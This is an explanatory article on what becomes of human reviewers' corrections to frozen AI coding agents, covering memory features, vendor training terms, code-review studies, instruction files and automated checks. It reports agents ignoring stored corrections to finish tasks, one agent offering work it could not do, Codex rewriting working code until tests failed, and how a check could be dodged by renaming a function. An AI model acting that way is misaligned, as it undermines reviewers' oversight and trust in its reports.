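# What happens to reviewers' corrections when an AI model cannot learn from them

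## What happens to a correction after a reviewer writes it?

A correction is a reviewer's comment, edit, rejection or rewrite that responds to a flaw in a piece of work. Editors correct reporters, senior doctors amend junior doctors' notes, and programmers ask each other to change code before it goes live. These corrections can fix the work and also teach the person who wrote it. But AI models now write a growing share of the work that people review, and a correction to a model's work usually fixes the work without changing the model, so the model can make the same mistake again the next day.

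A language model produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that only training changes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." An untrained model fills the gap almost at random. Training adjusts the weights slightly over millions of sentences until "right", "around" and "back" become likely answers. The lesson is stored as small changes to a great many numbers, so nobody can look it up or delete it as a single line.

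A model also draws on its context, the text it receives for one task, such as instructions, files and the conversation so far. If a user writes that a meeting has moved to Thursday, the model can use that in its next answer. But the text doesn't change the model's weights, so a new conversation starts without it. Contexts have grown long. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about two million tokens (words or fragments of words), or some 25 novels, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an early-2026 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI. The extra room helps with the current task, but the text still doesn't carry over to the next one.

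Developers normally freeze a model before release instead of letting it go on training while people use it, so its weights stay the same for as long as it is in service. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. Users then get the same model that the evaluators tested, so the test results hold until the next version. Freezing also protects the model's existing abilities, which new training tends to overwrite. Researchers first saw this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in small networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer also points out that if every piece of feedback changed the model, hostile users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably erode its earlier training.

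Developers periodically replace a frozen model with a new version, which they train on collected feedback and test before release. This process, called batch training, is the usual way for a user's correction to reach the weights, if it reaches them at all.

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, an AI model that can read files, edit them and run programs with little supervision. The company has retired an old function for charging customers' cards and written a new one. On Monday the agent calls the old function, and a reviewer comments that it is retired and the agent should use its replacement. The agent fixes the line. On Tuesday, during another task, the agent calls the old function again, and the reviewer writes the same comment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a similar problem, in which a coding assistant repeats a mistake after its users have corrected it a hundred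 times.

### Five destinations for one comment

A reviewer's correction can be applied to the code under review, kept in the context of the agent's current session, saved in a written memory, added to a dataset for training a later model, or used immediately to update the model's weights. These uses differ in who benefits from the correction, how long the benefit lasts, and who can read or undo what it changed.

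The nearest place a correction can end up is the code. On GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many programmers store and review their work, an AI agent submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that people review before it joins the main code. Since August 2025, GitHub's own agent, Copilot, has responded only to comments that mention @copilot and come from someone with write access to the repository, the project's shared store of files, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025). The rule lets people leave notes for each other without setting the agent to work. If the reviewer omits the tag, a colleague may still fix the line by hand. Whether the agent or a colleague fixes the line, the company that makes the program and its customers benefit for as long as the correction stays in. Everyone with access to the repository can read the comment and the change, and a programmer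 can reverse the change in minutes.

A tagged comment also enters the agent's context. When Copilot starts a new session on the same pull request, GitHub carries over context from the earlier one, so the agent still has the reviewer's objection available while it finishes the work. The comment generally carries no further than that. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each session begins with a fresh context window, so the reviewer benefits for a few hours at most. Whoever runs the session can read most of the context, though Anthropic notes that some of it never appears on the user's screen, and can clear all of it by starting a new session.

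To reach Tuesday's task, the comment has to become written memory, meaning notes, rules or past corrections that software stores as text and adds to the context of later tasks. People write some of this memory by hand in rule files, and agents write the rest. In Claude Code, the model writes notes based on a user's corrections, and the software loads them at the start of every conversation. GitHub's equivalent, Copilot Memory, stores facts about a repository separately from the preferences of each user. A repository fact is available to everyone who uses the feature in that repository, but a preference is available only to the person it came from. If the software files Monday's comment as the reviewer's preference, the agent may keep calling the old function for everyone else. Repository facts don't carry over to other repositories, so a company with payment code in six repositories needs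 to teach the same correction six times.

GitHub also deletes any note that goes unused for 28 days, though each successful use may restart that period. A team that changes its payment code once a quarter could therefore lose the note before it is needed again. GitHub stores each repository fact with a citation to the code that supports it, and Copilot checks the citation against the current code before using the fact. This check excludes outdated notes, but it might also exclude a true one if the decision to retire the function isn't written down and the function is still in the code.

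Written memory is at least easy to inspect. Repository owners can read and delete repository facts, and users can do the same with their own preferences. On business plans, an administrator can also delete users' preferences. According to *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, Microsoft's guide to its code editor, asking the agent to forget a memory only downvotes it, while deleting a repository fact in the settings removes it for everyone. Anthropic describes its agent's notes as "context, not enforced configuration", so the agent can have the rule about the payment function in its context and still break it.

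A developer may also add the comment to a dataset for training a later model. GitHub collects data from individual Copilot users for this purpose, including the suggestions they accept or modify, the comments and documentation they write, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had already trained models on Microsoft employees' interactions, and reports that users then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages, though it gives no figures. Any improvement reaches every user of the later model, but only once that model is released.

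The reviewer cannot see what happens to the comment after that and can only partly withdraw it. GitHub promises in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) to stop collecting data once a user opts out. Anthropic promises in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) to leave deleted conversations out of future training. Neither opting out nor deleting a conversation removes anything from a model that has already trained on the data.

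The most direct route would be to change the model's weights on Monday afternoon through an online training channel, which repeatedly updates the weights of a model in service using feedback from ordinary use. The change would reach everyone who uses those weights, including programmers at other companies who have never heard of the payment function, and it would last until later training overwrote it. Nobody could read the change as a sentence or reliably remove it alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts a harmful document in a memory store, which its owner can delete, with a harmful pattern in the weights, which no one yet knows how to remove reliably. The developer could return to a saved copy of the old weights, but the model would lose everything it had learned since.

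In late 2026 people routinely use corrections to fix the work, steer the current session and fill written memories. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced that change in March, although the feature is still labelled a preview. Providers commonly collect corrections for batch training from individuals' accounts, but this collection is off by default on companies' accounts. Live changes to a model's weights are still the exception. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that the most capable models did not yet have such updates at scale, and the research systems that did were small. Google's HOPE, an experimental design in which some weights update quickly and others hold steady, had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for the company's Gemini 3 Pro. The best-known commercial case is the coding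 tool Cursor, whose maker has repeatedly used people's reactions to retrain models already in service.

### Why the comment often stops early

There is no technical barrier to adding a reviewer's comment to a training dataset, but the comment would have to pass between organisations. The reviewer's employer owns the code and holds the account, while the model's developer holds the weights. Often the two deal through the vendor of the coding tool, which has contracts with both.

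For business customers, those contracts usually prohibit training. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content", which covers what customers submit and what the model returns, and must treat that content as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic describes itself in this setting as a processor, a term from data-protection law for a firm that handles data only as its customer instructs. This arrangement suits a company whose code is a trade secret, but it also means the model cannot learn from that company's reviewers.

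Individual users get different defaults. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes training on people's conversations as one way ChatGPT improves, and users who don't want this have to opt out. The table compares three providers. An API is the interface companies use to build a model into their own software.

| Provider | Individuals' accounts | Business accounts | How a business can allow training |
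|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Trains on chats and coding sessions if the user allows it; keeps them for five years in that case, otherwise for 30 days | Does not train by default | Feedback buttons; Development Partner Program |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT, API) | May train on content unless the user opts out | Does not train by default | Opt-in sharing of feedback, test data or API traffic |
| GitHub (Copilot) | Since 24 April 2026, trains on data from Free, Pro and Pro+ accounts unless the user opts out | Does not train on Business or Enterprise data | None in the 2026 update |

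The exceptions for business customers apply only when the customer opts in. OpenAI lets an organisation turn on data sharing for a single project or for all its projects. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer that joins the Development Partner Program lets Anthropic train on whatever the customer submits.

According to the business edition of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets Anthropic store the entire related conversation for up to five years and perhaps train on it, unless an owner of the customer's account has disabled the button. A correction written in a pull request, however careful, gives Anthropic nothing to train on. The consumer edition has the same rule for ratings. It adds that conversations which trigger a safety review may help train the models that Anthropic's safeguards team uses, whatever the user chose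 about training in general.

A correction is less likely to reach the model that made the mistake when the reviewer uses that model through another company's tool. Copilot runs models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside Microsoft's own, and GitHub relies on agreements and public commitments under which those outside developers do not train on the data. GitHub also does not pass individuals' interaction data to them for training, though it may share the data with Microsoft. If a programmer on an individual plan corrects a Claude model in Copilot, the correction may therefore help train a Microsoft model, but not Claude. Anthropic does retain prompts and outputs when Copilot runs Claude Fable 5, but it does so to detect harmful use, and permission to keep data does not include permission to train on it.

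Under standard business terms, the comment about the payment function can at most be saved to written memory. Even that may not happen, because GitHub leaves Copilot Memory off for organisations until an administrator turns it on, and employees can still opt out.

A company that wants its reviewers' comments to change a model's weights can try to train its own variant. Anthropic's service terms allow for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, on a customer's data for that customer's use alone. Transformer reports that Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers train a thin layer of extra weights on top of a frozen Gemini model. Saving the agent's transcripts and training an independent coding model on them is legally riskier, because Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using the service to train competing AI models without its approval. The terms do not specify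 whether an in-house model that only writes payment code would count as a competitor.

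## What is lost when the author cannot learn from review?

A reviewer catches flaws in the current work, and the author learns to avoid them next time. When the author is a frozen model, only the corrections to the current work last.

Programmers valued the second job long before AI agents wrote code. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers at Microsoft, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the programmers' top reason for reviewing, and 44% ranked it first. Yet only 78 of the 570 comments (14%) concerned defects, and most of those were about small logic errors. About twice as many proposed improvements, such as making code easier to read or deleting unused code.

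All but one of the people interviewed also described review as a way to learn, though the interviewers didn't ask about it. Authors picked up the team's conventions, and reviewers got to know parts of the program they hadn't written. The amount of teaching is hard to measure. Only 12 comments in the sample were plainly lessons, such as a pointer to internal documentation, and just 8% of the programmers ranked sharing knowledge as their first reason to review. But comments that don't look like lessons can still teach. A new colleague who reads once that the old payment function is retired will probably not call it again. Much of the teaching in review seems to happen while reviewers are catching flaws, so its loss is easy to overlook.

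### Zig's bet on the contributor

A volunteer project may gain more from teaching contributors than from the code under review. Loris Cro, who is employed by the Zig programming language's foundation, makes this argument about Zig in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). Maintainers, who run such projects, could often write a change themselves faster than they could help a newcomer get it right. The help isn't worth the time for that one pull request, but Zig's maintainers give it because a contributor who stays becomes more productive and more trusted, and most of the value comes from the later work.

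Cro calls this "contributor poker", after the card player's advice to play the person, not the cards. Some of Zig's bets on contributors have turned out well. Cro credits Ryan Liptak with Zig's ability to compile Windows resource files, and says Frank Denis's work on the cryptography library would be hard to put a price on.

Someone who merely passes on a model's output is a bad bet by this reasoning. Zig's maintainers received AI-written pull requests that didn't compile and first submissions of 10,000 lines. Some people denied using a model and then relayed its mistaken answers to the reviewers' questions. Cro accepts that these people misused the tool and that a good contributor could in theory use a model. But Zig already attracts more newcomers than its maintainers can help, so they lose little by choosing people who don't carry this risk. Zig's *Code of Conduct* bans model-written code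 and prose, as well as using a model to correct spelling, translate or look for bugs.

The argument is about people, so it would still apply if models learned on the job but the people submitting the models' work did not. With a frozen model, only the submitter can learn from the review. If the submitter learns nothing, the project gains only one pull request. The argument also depends on other newcomers being willing to contribute. A company whose programmers all use agents can't turn them away and wait for better candidates.

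The ban may also keep some useful code out of Zig. Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025, has its own modified version of Zig, and its developers recently made Bun compile four times faster. Willison (2026) quotes them as saying that the ban is why they don't plan to offer the change to Zig. One of Zig's core contributors replied that the project would have refused the change anyway for technical reasons, so the case is weak evidence that the ban keeps useful code out.

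### How people review agents' code

Where AI-written code is welcome, some reviewers have changed how they write. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they took to be largely AI-written. When asked how communication changes with such work, 54 of the 195 respondents whose answers could be classified (27.7%) described a shift from mentoring to transactional review. One wrote that human authors need empathy and explanations so that they learn, but that with AI "I can be totally blunt." Asked separately which habits they had changed, 12 of 200 described shorter, more procedural feedback with less teaching.

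The respondents' reasons were largely about fairness. Of 128 people who discussed the effort behind a contribution, 73 said their own effort depended on the contributor's, and 58 said they mostly audit work that shows little human effort. Another respondent was tired of giving an AI unwritten knowledge about the project "over and over again".

These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour. The questionnaire compared human and AI work and mentioned low-effort AI contributions, which may have prompted respondents to look for differences. The 54 who reported less mentoring are under a quarter of the full sample. Another 48 of the 195 described similar standards, or even efficient communication, when a trusted person took responsibility for the code.

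Repeated review normally builds trust in an author as well as the author's skill, and that trust may suffer too. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same 239 people, found that 61.1% reported asking for more evidence before approving AI-written code. They also gave less weight to the author's track record. A colleague with a good record can expect lighter checks after a while, but many of these reviewers seem to start afresh with each AI-written pull request.

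Records of actual reviews partly support this. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code from 300 GitHub projects. People started 116,874 of them while reviewing another person's code and only 6,519 while reviewing an agent's. AI reviewers started the rest. When the reviewer was a person, conversations about human code averaged 1.76 rounds of comments. Those about agents' code averaged 11.8% more, or about one extra round in every five conversations.

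What the reviewers wrote differed more than how long they wrote for:

| Human reviewers' comments | On people's code | On agents' code |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the reasons for a change or its context | 31% | 17% |
| Explain something or point to a resource | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| Suggest a change without a question or a criticism | 11.7% | 32.6% |

Bare instructions are almost three times as common on agents' code as on people's, which fits the survey's account of transactional review. Reviewers also ask agents fewer questions, so they have fewer chances to learn why the code looks as it does. But they explain things to agents about as often as to people. A pointer to the right file helps an agent finish the task just as it does a person, so reviewers have a reason to give it even if the agent won't remember it.

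Zhong and colleagues used a language model to sort the comments, and its labels agreed closely with a researcher's on a sample. They recognised agents' code by the account that submitted it, so code that people generated with AI and submitted under their own names counts as human. This probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

They also found that 47.6% of conversations about people's code led to a related change without any agent joining in, while only 17.5% of those about agents' code did so after the reviewer's opening comments. The second figure leaves out later fixes, and in two thirds of these conversations the agent replied and the discussion went on. In one exchange of 16 turns, an agent offered to move part of its work into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent said it couldn't create one. The reviewer then asked the agent to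 mention such limits before making an offer. A human colleague would probably remember that request, but a frozen agent is just as likely to make the same offer in its next session.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 agents' pull requests got no review of any kind. All were in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, the site's measure of popularity. In projects where the researchers could compare the two, people's pull requests went without review more often than agents' did (35% versus 29%).

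The comments differed more sharply. In those same projects, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests steered an agent, for example by telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% of those on people's pull requests. Some of this gap arises because reviewers have to tag Copilot even for an ordinary correction, and the researchers' software counted an agent's name next to a verb such as "fix" as steering.

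Many of the comments on agents' code concern habits that a newcomer would normally pick up within a few reviews. Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, had a language model sort about 19,000 comments by theme. Features and logic made up 38.5%, and another 46% or so dealt with restructuring, documentation, style, and changes that the reviewer wanted undone. However, the researchers do not describe removing comments by automated reviewers, and Duma and colleagues found that AI agents wrote 72% of the comments in the same collection of pull requests. The themes may therefore reflect what AI reviewers look for as much as what human reviewers look for. None of these studies counted how often a reviewer had to repeat a correction.

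### What a repeated correction costs

Suppose an author completes 500 tasks in a year and makes a certain mistake in 10% of them. Each time, a reviewer spends six minutes finding the mistake, writing the comment and checking the fix. If the author cannot learn from the comments, it will make the mistake about 50 times that year, and the reviewer will spend about five hours correcting it.

Now suppose that the author has an even chance of learning from each correction. All such authors need a first correction, half need a second, a quarter need a third, and so on. The average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 corrections, or 12 minutes. An author who learns from each correction with probability *p* needs about 1/*p* corrections, so even one with a one-in-ten chance needs only about ten, or an hour.

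Reviewers also miss some mistakes. If they catch nine out of ten, they miss about five of the frozen author's mistakes in the year, compared with an average of 0.2 for the author with an even chance of learning, who soon stops making them. For a retired payment function, the missed mistakes may matter more than the reviewer's five hours.

The calculation assumes that people never forget a lesson and that reviewers don't get faster with practice. It also assumes that nobody writes the agent a rule against the mistake, as one of Rahman and colleagues' respondents does after each comment that meaningfully changes the code. Still, the gap is 25-fold, and it helps explain why reviewers write differently for agents. Two careful explanations of 15 minutes each would take half an hour and could save more than four hours with a human author. With a frozen author, the extra nine minutes have no benefit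 beyond the current session.

Translators met this problem before programmers did. Many of them post-edit, or correct the output of translation software. In *PEPr* (2013), Simard and Foster observed that post-editors "often find themselves repeatedly correcting the same errors" and proposed software that learns a translator's corrections and applies them to later output. Simulations suggested that it could save substantial work on repetitive documents. In the user study *Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors* (2019), professional translators were more productive and produced better translations with a system that learned from each correction.

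Translators still have to make the same correction repeatedly. For *APEX-VW*, Escribe, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026) hired professionals to correct Spanish machine translations of British health service documents about virtual wards, a form of hospital care at home. The term "virtual ward" appears 35 times in one document. The software mostly translated it as *sala virtual*, but the linguists preferred *unidad de hospitalización virtual* and had to insert it wherever the term appeared. In a longer document with 254 uses, the software wrote *sala virtual* 219 times and used several other versions elsewhere, so the translator had to make the terms consistent as well as correct. These counts describe a hard case, because the researchers chose documents with repetitive vocabulary and generated every translation in advance, so no system could learn during the job. But according to Escribe and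 colleagues, common translation tools generally don't apply a new correction beyond nearly identical sentences.

### Patel's argument

In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel argued that this inability to improve is a main reason companies struggle to get humanlike work out of AI models. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the results five out of ten. The models' starting ability bothered Patel less than their failure to improve. Patel's human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about the audience and about their own work, without anyone having to design a training programme for each of them.

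Patel compares correcting a model that cannot learn to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake, and the teacher writes instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. However good the instructions get, no student learns to play. A model can improve within a session. After Patel rewrote several bad paragraphs of an essay, the model began to make good suggestions for the next one, but it lost what it had picked up about Patel's style when the session ended.

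Patel concludes from this that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gives even odds that by 2032 an AI will learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. The consequences could then be large, because copies of a model could pool what they learn. Across a thousand teams like the one in the worked example, human authors with an even chance of learning from each correction would need about 2,000 corrections in total, while a model that shared its lessons across all its copies might need two.

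The rating of five out of ten was for the models of mid-2025 and is a poor guide to those of late 2026. The point about learning is less dated, since developers still freeze most models before release. But it rests largely on one person's experience with editing and writing, where taste matters and is hard to put into words. The inability to learn may do less harm in other kinds of work.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that users could recover much of the loss with more effort. Patel could give the model edited examples at the start of each session, and a programmer could leave a comment in the code explaining why an improvement must stay. Mowshowitz adds that people are also expensive to train. Some employees bring in no profit for years, and American doctors need four years of medical school and then a subsidised residency. The worked example overstates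 the human author's advantage because it counts the 12 minutes of correction but not the years of schooling that let someone learn from a two-line comment.

Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who agrees that learning on the job is very useful but thinks other weaknesses usually hold models back. In programming, he wrote, they were typically just bad at working as agents, or confused. This objection was fair in 2025 but probably weakens as models improve. Once a model rarely makes general programming errors, a larger share of its remaining mistakes will come from missing facts about one team's code that it had no way to know.

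### What softens the loss

Even when the model learns nothing, the person who submitted the agent's work and their colleagues may learn from reading the comments. Some of the Microsoft staff whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed read reviews to learn. In Duma and colleagues' full collection, people took part in reviewing about 16% of agents' pull requests. In projects that allowed a comparison with people's own pull requests, the share was 30%, much the same as for people's, so agents' work there offers about as many chances to learn.

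This learning gives the team another reviewer, which is useful, but it doesn't stop the agent's mistakes. A programmer who now knows that the payment function is retired still has to warn the agent before each task or catch its use of the old function afterwards.

Reviewers can also save time by being blunt. If they cut each comment in the worked example from six minutes to two, the frozen author takes up 100 minutes of their time a year instead of 300, which is still about eight times as much as the author who learns. But other readers learn less from blunt comments. "Use the new function" is enough for the agent, but it doesn't tell a junior colleague why the team retired the old one.

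Better models may bring the most relief, because developers release new versions every few months. If a new model arrives after four months and no longer makes the mistake, the reviewer will have written about 17 corrections instead of 50, and spent an hour and 40 minutes on them instead of five hours. Whether this happens depends on the mistake. A model trained on more and better code may well stop mishandling dates or failing to test for empty input. But that training won't teach it that one company has retired a payment function, particularly when the company's contract forbids the developer to train on its reviewers' comments. Nor will it teach the model an editor's taste or a hospital's preferred name for its virtual wards, so the reviewer will have to explain these to the new model too.

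## Can corrections be kept outside the model?

To avoid explaining the payment function to every new model, a team can write the explanation down and have software pass it on, without changing the model's weights. The team can add a rule to an instruction file, save an entry in a memory that software searches before each task, or write an automated check that blocks the old function.

### Three ways to store Monday's comment

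An instruction file is a text file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a team keeps with its code. The agent's software adds it to the context at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source repositories that have one.

After Monday's review, someone adds a line to the agents' instruction file, such as "Don't call the old card-charging function. Use the new one." *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports that a single author is responsible for 96% of the average AGENTS.md. Some teams have a routine for adding rules. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes one in which an accepted review comment becomes a rule if it concerns a kind of mistake that could recur. One such rule requires agents to put new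 internal web clients on a security allowlist, and includes the reason, the date and the review comment that led to it.

On Tuesday the agent has the payment rule in its context before it opens any code. If it ignores the rule, nothing stops it, and the reviewer has to catch the mistake again.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one, Mistral Vibe, that loads a subfolder's instruction file only when it reads something in that subfolder, instead of at the start. A rule in the payments folder would take up no room in unrelated tasks. But an agent working in the checkout folder could call the old function without loading the rule.

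A memory entry might contain the same sentence, but the agent or a separate program writes it, based on the conversation with the reviewer. Before each task, software searches the store and adds the few entries that look most relevant to the context, which keeps the context short even if the team has thousands of entries. But if Tuesday's task is to add gift cards to the shop, the search may not return an entry about charging cards, and nobody will notice it is missing. Even when the search returns the entry, the agent can ignore it, just as it can ignore a rule.

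For the automated check, a programmer writes a small program that searches new code for the old function's name whenever the agent tries to save its changes or submit a pull request. The agent doesn't need to have read anything beforehand. If the new code calls the old function, the check rejects the change and prints a message naming the replacement, so the agent can fix the line before a reviewer sees it.

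### Do agents follow written rules?

Instruction files do little to help agents solve programming tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues gave four coding agents 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from lesser-known ones whose developers had written an instruction file. The developers' files raised the agents' success rate by 2.4% on average, which could be chance. Files the agents generated themselves lowered it slightly and made the work over 20% more expensive, because the agents ran more tests and explored more of the code.

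Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code solved between 53% and 56% of its tasks whether it had no file, a file always in its context, or notes it could look up. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved between 53% and 59%. With so few tasks, the experiment would have missed even a 30-point improvement more than 40% of the time. But Khatri examined the near misses and found that the agents usually lacked skill, not information. One agent built an entire optimisation with a single bug, which no instruction file would have prevented.

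Neither study is much evidence about the payment rule. In both, a task counted as solved if the code passed its tests. Code that calls the old function might well pass, since a retired function often still works, but the reviewer would still object to it. Khatri also left open whether a file helps when it contains a fact the agent couldn't work out for itself, such as a decision the team made in a meeting.

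For stored corrections, the more relevant finding is that agents generally followed the instructions in the file in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments. Agents used uv, a program for managing Python software, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't.

Agents are less consistent in ordinary use. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits, or saved sets of changes, that agents made in 268 repositories. They tested whether commits obeyed particular instructions using scripts written by a language model. Agents obeyed more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others practically never. A team therefore can't assume that a new rule works, and has to check the next few tasks in which the rule applies.

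Written rules may be hardest to enforce when they require an agent to stop. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' policies about AI, including bans like Zig's. On their own, the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, and none refused to contribute where the rules required it. Quoting the ban in the prompt changed the behaviour of only one agent, which then refused 10% of the time. The payment rule is probably easier to follow, because the agent can obey it and still finish its task.

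### Does a searchable memory work better?

Researchers were turning edits into written preferences before coding agents had instruction files. In 2024, Ge Gao and colleagues had a language model infer what a user wanted from the user's edits, store a description of it, and use that description in later prompts. The users were simulated, with hidden writing preferences. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) adopted the same two test settings and the same measure of success, edit cost. Edit cost counts the small changes needed to turn the model's draft into the user's version, so it should fall as the system gets better at inferring the user's preferences.

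More elaborate memory systems have since appeared, but they don't reliably beat a plain search. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, compared three of them, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, with ordinary search through saved conversations. A language model played users who commented on a system's answers, and the system then had to do new tasks from the same areas, which included law, academic work and everyday writing. None of the three was consistently better than search. On tasks with short prompts and long answers, a model with no memory did better than every system that had one.

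Ai and colleagues suggest that these systems store feedback as if it were facts about the user. But a comment such as "this summary is too technical" is about an earlier attempt, and the system has to work out what to do differently next time. The main experiments used a small model with 8 billion weights, so stronger models may make better use of the same comments.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, compared rules, memory and checks directly. In about two months of one programmer's work with coding agents, they found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. They used these cases to build 19 new tasks with 29 preferences to follow, such as deleting temporary files before finishing. They left the preferences out of the task descriptions and averaged the results over six models.

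| What the agent received with the task | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Up to five past corrections retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, plus checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Agents given only the relevant rules did no better than agents given all 29, so finding the right rule was not the main difficulty. Some agents acknowledged a correction or repeated it in their plan but then didn't follow it. Others treated corrections as less important than finishing the task.

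In the worked example, the frozen author made the payment mistake 50 times a year. If that number fell in the same proportions as in the table, it would be about 42 with Mem0, 33 with written rules and 22 with rules and checks. These figures are only an illustration, because the preferences came from one person and many concerned style or ways of working.

Zhou and colleagues also built a system, TellOnce, that automatically turns a user's corrections into rules and checks. They tested it with simulated users who stopped giving corrections after the learning phase. On one set of tasks, the model GPT-5.6 Sol broke a preference in every answer without memory, in 81.5% of answers with the best competing memory system, and in 39.2% with TellOnce. Its scores on the tasks themselves barely changed. When the feedback was about solving programming problems instead of personal preferences, TellOnce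 raised the quality of first attempts at new problems by less than two points out of 100. Written corrections seem more useful for telling an agent what a particular user wants than for making it more skilful.

### Checks catch what the agent ignores

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a system called ContextCov that converts the rules in an AGENTS.md file into checks outside the model. Agents followed the rules 88.3% of the time with these checks and 67.0% of the time when the rules were only in their prompt. A check doesn't depend on the agent's attention, which probably explains much of the difference.

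Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, saw the same contrast on a much smaller scale. Aliabadi had three AI tools edit a personal collection of notes and scripts every day for six weeks, and recorded 118 failures. In one, an agent added an item without updating the totals quoted elsewhere in the collection. Aliabadi replayed this task on copies of the collection. Without a check, the agent left wrong totals in all three runs. With a check that blocked the change from being saved and listed the lines to fix, the agent corrected them in both of the runs in which it did the task. An older model overestimated how long a job would take in two of three runs, whether or not it was given a written rule against doing so.

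Somebody still has to write the check correctly. A simple search for the old payment function's name would also reject a harmless note explaining why the team retired the function. One of Aliabadi's checks similarly blocked a documentation edit that only quoted a forbidden command. The same check missed a dangerous command if the agent typed an extra option in the middle. An agent could get past the payment check by copying the old function's code under a new name.

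TellOnce tests each check before using it. It generates examples that obey the rule, break it or have nothing to do with it, then asks a language model, in a separate request, to label them without seeing the expected answers. TellOnce uses the check only if the labels match the expected answers and the check gives the right result on every example. If TellOnce can't produce a reliable check, it keeps the correction as a written rule.

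Many corrections will stay in that form. A program can search for a function's name, but it can't easily tell whether an explanation is confusing or a paragraph sounds like Dwarkesh Patel. Language models can judge such things, and TellOnce uses them for this, but they can be wrong too.

### How stored corrections go wrong

People add rules more readily than they remove them. Aliabadi cites a survey in which 78% of developers said they had changed their rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding a prohibition. Aliabadi also cites a study of 1,867 repositories in which the average instruction file more than tripled in length over its lifetime. Aliabadi's own file nearly quadrupled in two weeks. Many of its rules were then moved into other files because of a length limit, but the total kept rising. Aliabadi cut the total by a third by hand, but within three weeks it had grown by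 another 27%.

Long files may do less harm than this suggests. An experiment with 1,650 sessions, which Aliabadi also cites, found no significant effect of a file's length, its order or conflicting instructions on how well agents complied. But the team still pays for the extra text in every session, and someone has to keep all of it accurate.

Agents can follow an outdated rule even when they report that the code contradicts it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects where the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project, and 90.1% of their choices followed the file. Claude Code pointed out the disagreement in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and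 the project's tests failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive the two sources. The software presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. To fix this, Xu and Wu added one sentence telling agents to follow the code when it disagrees with the documentation, and to report the disagreement. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

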